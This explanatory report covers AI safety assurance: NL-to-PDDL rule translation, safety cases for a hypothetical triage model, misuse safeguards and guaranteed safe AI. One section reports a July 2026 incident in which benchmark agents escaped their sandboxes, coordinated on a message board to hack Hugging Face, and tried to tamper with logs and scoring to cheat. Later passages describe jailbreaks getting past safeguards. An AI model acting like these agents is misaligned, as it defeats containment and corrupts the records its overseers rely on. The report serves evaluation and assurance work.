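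*Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 mini scored 26.7% on Planetarium problems, and 41.7% with one worked example in the prompt. On a second benchmark, where a program generates the descriptions from the correct answers, the score fell from 84.2% to 71.4% with the example. Automatic checks were a poor substitute for comparing outputs with the correct answer. Even with the worked example, 20% of the Planetarium outputs passed every check without matching the correct problem. One check, a review by a language model, agreed with a human reader in only 13 of 24 cases.

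Accuracy is much higher when the model translates less. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) gave models the formal vocabulary and asked them to write only the goal. Six models from 2025 handled 92% to 96% of 90 goals correctly. Half the goals could not be expressed in the vocabulary, but each model still wrote a formal goal for two to four of those 45. The same error in a safety rule would be serious, because the company would believe it had a protection that the checker can't provide. The test was small, and the researchers' own company supplied the goals.

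None of these experiments translated safety rules. A rule such as "only payroll staff may receive salary data" is short and uses a fixed vocabulary, so translating it is probably more like the task that Balyo and colleagues set than like translating a whole puzzle. But even if each rule has a 96% chance of being translated correctly and errors are independent, the chance that 30 rules are all correct is 29%. A person still has to read each translated rule and test it on cases with known answers.

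The other problems that Dantas and colleagues rank highest are keeping whole tasks safe, which includes finding a safe alternative when an action is blocked, and verifying long plans. Existing systems verify plans of about 5 to 30 actions. Interaction between agents ranks lower on their list of ten problems, but events in July 2026 are a reason to rank it higher.

### Agents that left their test environment

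That month, OpenAI was running agents on a cybersecurity benchmark. About 1,200 agents, each in a sandbox meant to isolate it, used an unauthorised message board. Over several days, agents used the board to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two people from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices.

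Accounts of the agents' aim differ. The Decoder reported OpenAI's earlier explanation that the agents were trying to steal solutions to the benchmark. The Redwood investigator's summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), emphasises attempts to make the benchmark's scoring software accept cheating, including attempts to tamper with logs. The investigation was short, and OpenAI defined the period it covered.

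No outside attacker altered the agents' task in either account. In the notation for robust safety, A(x) contained only x, and the output still fell outside S(x). The agents were unsafe without any attack, so evidence that they resisted hostile prompts could not have shown they were safe. Their inputs did change later, because they could read one another's messages. An analysis of several agents therefore has to include in A(x) whatever the other agents might write, even if no outsider is involved.

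Action checks depend on sandboxes that contain every action and on logs and scores that can be trusted. In the OpenAI incidents, some actions escaped the sandboxes, and the logs and scores were themselves targets, so a checker that relied on them would not have had trustworthy inputs. The Decoder reports that, according to METR, Anthropic has described similar incidents in which agents escaped sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and METR has documented dozens more across the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the work.

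### What testing beforehand could have shown

Jailbreak prompts would have been the wrong test, because the ordinary task was enough to cause the breach. Testers could instead have attacked the containment by telling people, or a closely supervised agent, to reach an outside system by any route. One success would have refuted the claim that the sandboxes were isolated, without anyone having to predict why an agent might try to leave. A failed attempt would have been weak evidence of isolation, as with any search that finds nothing.

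Small tests can also miss what happens at full scale. Suppose one agent in 1,000 finds a way around its restrictions. Fifty separate trials would miss this 95% of the time, but among 1,200 agents there is a 70% chance that at least one would find it. If the agents share a message board, they can all use one agent's discovery. Testing each agent alone would show neither the sharing nor the joint attack that followed.

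Running more agents for longer would have made a failure more likely to appear, but the July attack happened during an evaluation. Containment therefore has to work before the first capable agent starts. Engineers can first test it with ordinary programs that try known routes out of the sandbox, although these will miss any route that only a capable agent would find.

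## Judging a combined claim of safety and robustness

A reviewer can't check a claim that a system is safe and robust until the supplier explains what supports it. Engineers set this out in an assurance case, which consists of a top claim, the sub-claims that support it, the evidence for each sub-claim, and the assumptions that connect them. They usually call an assurance case about safety a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) quotes the UK Ministry of Defence's standard, under which a safety case must show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". A safety case written for one hospital therefore needs new evidence before another hospital can rely on it.

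### A triage model with one weak link

In this invented example, a hospital wants to use a model to sort patients as they arrive in the emergency department. The model takes each patient's age, heart rate, blood pressure, temperature and blood oxygen as input and outputs "see now", "see soon" or "can wait". The supplier's top claim is that the model will assign "can wait" to at most 1 in 1,000 patients who need urgent treatment, even if readings are wrong or somebody has altered them.

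| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| "Can wait" is the only answer that endangers these patients | Three doctors reviewed 400 past cases | Nurses treat "see soon" patients within 15 minutes |
| The model never tells such a patient "can wait" if every reading is within 5% of the true value | A verifier proved this for all 6,000 urgent patients in the hospital's records | Future patients resemble past ones, and the verifier is sound |
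| Every reading is within 5% of the true value | A technician checked the monitors on 200 patients and found no larger error | Nobody alters the readings on their way to the model |
| The hospital runs the model that the supplier verified | The two files are identical | Nobody updates the model later |

The proofs are the strongest part of this case. With no failures among 6,000 patients, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/6,000, or 0.05%. The technician's check also found no failures, but it covered only 200 patients, so its upper bound is 3/200, or 1.5%. Together, the two bounds allow up to 1.55% of urgent patients to be at risk, fifteen times the rate in the top claim.

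The true rate is probably much lower, because a reading that is off by more than 5% won't always change the answer. But the case has no evidence of how often it does. If the technician checked 6,000 patients and again found no error above 5%, the two bounds would add up to 0.1%, just enough for the top claim. Since each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, the reviewer could then be at least 90% confident in the total.

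Checking more patients would still not account for an attacker. The technician measured how often monitors go wrong by themselves, but the top claim also covers readings that somebody has altered. Only an assumption in the last column supports that part of the claim.

### What to ask the supplier

The reviewer should ask the following questions in order, because the answer to each one determines what the later answers are worth.

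1. **Which harm?** The top claim concerns urgent patients who are told to wait. A model that answered "see now" for everyone would satisfy it and fill the department with people who have sprained ankles. The supplier needs a second claim that limits unnecessary urgency.
2. **Which attacker?** The supplier should name people who would gain from a wrong answer and say what they can reach. A patient who wants to be seen sooner can run up the stairs before a nurse measures the heart rate. A criminal demanding a ransom may be able to get into the hospital's network. The 5% limit describes neither of them.
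3. **Which inputs?** If the 6,000 records contain no children, the proofs don't cover children. The problem is worse in medicine than in most fields. Participants in the workshop behind *Science of Safe AI* pointed out that every new patient might differ from the training data in some way that matters.
4. **Which version of the system?** This includes the model's parameters, the monitors, the software that converts units and the number of nurses on duty. If the supplier retrains the model every month on new patients, each month's model needs new proofs. The workshop listed statistical methods for evaluating models that keep changing in this way as a significant gap.
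5. **Proof or search?** The triage case uses both proof and statistics. It proves something about each recorded patient and then estimates how often the same would hold for others. A supplier who reports only that an attack failed has shown less than either.
6. **Who checked the checker?** Verifiers sometimes report false proofs, so the reviewer needs the tool's record on problems with known answers. In the triage case, people also decided which past patients had needed urgent treatment. If they relied on the original triage notes, they may have missed the patients whom the nurses had also missed.
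7. **What happens outside the assumptions?** A sensor will sometimes slip off a finger. A monitoring program can catch an oxygen reading of zero and call a nurse, but it can't recognise a plausible reading that happens to be wrong, because nobody knows the true value at that moment.

A good answer to one question can't make up for a missing answer to another. The supplier of the triage model, for example, has an excellent answer to the fifth question but hardly any answer to the second.

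### When both reviews pass

Hospitals often commission separate safety and security reviews, and a system can pass both even though the combined claim of safety and robustness is false. Suppose a hospital measures each patient's blood oxygen with two sensors, and the safety reviewer finds that each gives a badly wrong reading once in 1,000 measurements. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard calculation for such a pair. If the failures are independent, both sensors fail together at most once in a million (1,000 × 1,000) measurements. The safety reviewer approves the system.

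The security reviewer finds that someone on the hospital's network can change a sensor's reading. This would normally be serious, but the reviewer rates it as minor because the other sensor would reveal the change, so the system passes the security review too.

Both sensors send their readings over the same network, so an attacker can change both at once. The safety reviewer assumed that the sensors fail independently, and the security reviewer assumed that the second sensor still works. The attacker can make both assumptions false, and only the other reviewer was in a position to test each one. The reviewers can fix this by exchanging their lists of assumptions, so that the security reviewer tries to break the claim that the sensors fail independently.

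Qi and colleagues worry about the same gap in lawmaking. Academics may call for "AI safety" rules that they mean to include security, while policymakers used to separating the two may write rules that leave security out. Nuclear energy negotiators and treaties dealt with safety and security separately for decades, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has recently suggested that the two communities work together more closely.

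Both reviews can also pass when patients run up the stairs to raise their heart rates. Suppose the department can treat ten "see now" patients an hour and normally gets eight. If four more an hour get marked "see now" this way, the queue grows by two patients an hour, and some of those waiting are genuine emergencies. The security reviewer finds no intruder, because patients are supposed to have their heart rates measured. The safety reviewer finds no urgent patient who was told to wait. The supplier's top claim also remains true, because it covers only the model's answers, not waiting times.

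### What official texts require

The main official texts divide the subject in different ways, and none of them settles a combined claim by itself.

| Text | Force | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Binding for high-risk systems | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity over the system's lifetime | How much of each is enough |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | Voluntary | "Safe" and "secure and resilient" as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI | How evidence for one bears on the other |
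| NIST taxonomy of attacks (2025) | Voluntary | Names for attacks, attackers' goals and defences | Which attacks matter for a given product |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) | Voluntary | How to use formal methods to assess a neural network's robustness | Whether the robust behaviour is safe |

The AI Act counts emergency triage systems as high-risk. Article 15 requires such systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". One paragraph of the article covers faults and errors, and another covers attacks, including adversarial examples and poisoned training data. Harm to health comes under a separate article on risk management, so a supplier has to connect robustness failures to the harm they could cause. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered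 by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

NIST, the US standards institute, defines safety in terms of danger to "human life, health, property, or the environment". It puts robustness under a separate characteristic, "valid and reliable", and discusses adversarial examples under a third, security. Qi and colleagues note that NIST's framework refers readers to fields like transport and healthcare for safety, but to NIST's own cybersecurity framework for security. A company that follows this advice may well end up with one team and report for safety and another for security. NIST's 2025 taxonomy is most useful for the question about the attacker, because it separates attacks on a model's inputs from poisoning of its training data and theft of private information. For generative models, it adds misuse as an attacker's goal.

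The ISO/IEC standard comes closest to the proofs in the triage case, but a supplier who follows it carefully could still prove that a wrong answer is stable, such as "can wait" for a patient with a heart attack.

### From jailbreaks to expected harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows how a hypothetical chatbot developer could turn a robustness test into a claim about harm. The developer's model could help inexperienced people cause large-scale harm, so the developer adds safeguards such as refusal training, filters and account bans. The top claim of the safety case is that the model, with these safeguards, does not raise the expected harm above a threshold T.

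The test measures how long people need to get around the safeguards:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need to ask.
2. A paid red team tries to get useful answers to them, and the developer records how many requests each member fulfils over time.
3. The developer adds the time that account bans would cost an attacker, which a separate team measures.
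4. A calculation called an uplift model estimates how many attackers would give up.

For step 4, let a be the number of attempts per year, D the damage from a successful one, f(t) the distribution of the time that attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) the chance of success after spending time t. The expected yearly harm is

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

The safeguards change p. Without safeguards, an attacker who can make Q requests a day needs r/Q days to make r requests. With safeguards, the same progress takes r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the extra time predicted from the red team's results. The developer compares R with the harm expected if nobody had the model.

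Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker needs 100 answers from a model and can use five a day, so the work takes 20 days without safeguards. Anyone who finishes has a 10% chance of success, and nobody succeeds without the model. If fifty people a year would spend 20 days on it, the expected number of successes is five a year. If the red team needs 40 extra days to get the 100 answers with the safeguards in place, the work takes 60 days. If only five of the fifty people would persist that long, the expected number falls to 0.5 a year.

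In this example, the safeguards prevent 90% of the expected harm even though the red team got every answer it wanted. A reviewer who looked only for a successful jailbreak would have concluded that the safeguards failed. Conversely, a filter that blocks 99% of hostile prompts adds little protection if an attacker can send hundreds of them in an afternoon.

Safeguards can also fail suddenly. If someone publishes a jailbreak that works for every request, E(r) drops to almost zero and the expected number of successes climbs back towards five. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the red team continue testing after release, and the developer promises to fix the problem or restrict access within a month. In their example simulation, the risk crossed the threshold three months after such a jailbreak appeared, so the one-month deadline was early enough. This works only for harms that take weeks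 to prepare, and they leave open the question of harms that an attacker could cause in a few days.

The case defines the harm and the attacker unusually well, but some of its evidence is thin. The attacker is a beginner with less than $30,000, so the claim does not cover experts or governments. The only evidence for several sub-claims, including the claim that the list of harmful requests is representative, is "expert assessment". Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and say that some of its assumptions are false, although a developer can choose values that overstate the risk.

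The sub-claim that the model behaves in tests as it does in use has become harder to defend since 2025. Part of the evidence for it is that language models didn't seem capable of faking good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. After the incidents of July 2026, in which agents tried to tamper with logs and scores, a developer would need newer evidence.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want much stronger guarantees than red teams can provide. They point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They compare AI with bridge-building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later reduced failures to under 0.4% per decade.

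Their proposal, guaranteed safe AI, has three components, and each can take weaker or stronger forms. The last column applies it to the invented triage model:

| Component | Purpose | A weak form | The most ambitious form | For the triage model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Predicts the effects of the AI's outputs | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A model proved consistent with the laws of physics | How patients deteriorate and how the queue grows |
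| Safety specification | Defines which effects are acceptable | A rule in plain English that another AI interprets | Everything people want, in every context | At most 1 in 1,000 urgent patients waits over 15 minutes |
| Verifier | Shows that the AI meets the specification in the world model | Improvised tests | A proof short enough for people to read | A bound on the share of urgent patients who wait too long |

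The world model has the same role as the physics in the proofs about controllers, but it covers every effect that matters to the specification. It would therefore show the patients who run up the stairs as a growing queue, if somebody had included them in the model.

### Can the world model be good enough?

Critics doubt that anyone can build such a model for the cases that matter. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and that nobody has a complete set of symbols for the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal methods to rule out certain bugs in its landing software, but no proof covered the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about 20% of the risk to software.

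Dickson also thinks the most serious threats are too complicated to model. To prove a new virus is harmless, he argues, one would have to simulate its effect on a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require accurate initial data about it. Researchers at Google spent years mapping one-millionth of a human brain, and the result filled 1.4 petabytes.

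*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the original proposal, argues that a world model must be sound but need not be exact. A model that specifies only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be correct without predicting its exact value. A model can also leave out detail. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, and the robot beat most human players. That simulation had no proven error bound, so the robot would need a monitor for a safety guarantee, one that detects when reality departs from the model and hands control to a simpler backup system.

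This reply works when a cautious model still permits useful actions. For a robot near a wall, a generous allowance for error means staying a few centimetres further away. For the triage model, a cautious description of the human body would have to allow that almost any patient might suddenly get worse, so the verifier could approve only the answer "see now".

Some questions are narrow enough to avoid the problem. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest proving that a DNA synthesiser can't produce any of a list of pathogens. Such a proof doesn't require a simulated body, but it also gives no protection against unlisted dangerous sequences.

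A guarantee also weakens the longer it has to hold. If the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that a proof over n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose a model of the emergency department has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong in any given minute. The guarantee then holds with a probability of at least 95% for an eight-hour shift, but only 36% for a week. The reply to critics accepts that guarantees may have to be short, and proposes renewing them regularly and switching to a safe mode whenever a new proof fails. Hospitals can't close when that happens, so they would need enough nurses to take over.

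More recent work supports parts of both positions. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites research on learned world models whose error could be measured, as a sound allowance requires. But Yu's survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) concludes that accurate predictions alone don't make a world model safe to rely on. Errors in observation, memory or feedback can still lead to unsafe decisions.

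### Can the specification be good enough?

Nobody has a formula for "harm". Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the person who receives it. A rule against advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful would require a reliable way to read a model's beliefs. An easier substitute, such as a list of banned topics, may match people's judgement in ordinary cases but fail once a capable system searches for ways to satisfy it. Dickson adds that even a real photograph can mislead when presented out of context.

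Dalrymple and colleagues reply that whole systems are sometimes easier to specify than their parts, as with a car that must keep its distance. They say that a specification can be stricter than necessary, and that AI systems could help people write specifications, for instance by finding cases where two drafts conflict. They also argue that most other approaches to AI safety require people to specify what the system should do.

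The last reply is true but doesn't help a reviewer decide whether this specification is good enough for this hospital. The suggestion to compare drafts is more practical. Two drafts of the triage rule might differ on a patient who waits 14 minutes and dies in the 15th minute, and a doctor could say which draft is right without knowing formal logic.

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects more broadly that the proposal only moves the problem, because the developer still has to convince people that the world model matches reality. He would rather spend the effort on listing threats directly. Defenders answer that every safety argument depends on assumptions about the world, and that they at least write theirs down. But developers also write them down in an ordinary assurance case, which takes much less work. A formal world model is worth the extra work where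 a verifier can find combinations of events that people would miss, which is more likely for a power grid than for a conversation.

### What the British programme had produced by 2026

The largest test of this idea is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Dalrymple started it, and work began in mid-2024. It aimed to show that advanced AI could run systems like energy grids under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

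ARIA has since changed much of this plan. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, so there was little point in paying a team to train special ones. ARIA cancelled that part and moved its £18 million to software tools for writing and checking proofs. It later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the main application. In the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann says that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

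The results so far are modest. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page describes only one project in detail, on supply chains for medicines. The project team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of their processes and is working with companies to test applications. The rest of the page mostly describes tools under construction and calls for proposals. The programme runs until the end of 2027, so it is too early to call it a failure, but a reviewer can't yet cite it as proof that the full approach works.

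Dickson's objection is weakest in cybersecurity, where the programme has moved, because a program's behaviour follows written rules and its world model can therefore be far more exact than a model of a patient. In an earlier project by the US agency DARPA, formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by a red team, including on a helicopter with people on board. Verified software could protect the triage model's readings on the hospital network. This would replace the supplier's weakest assumption with evidence, but it would not show that next year's patients resemble the 6,000 in the records.
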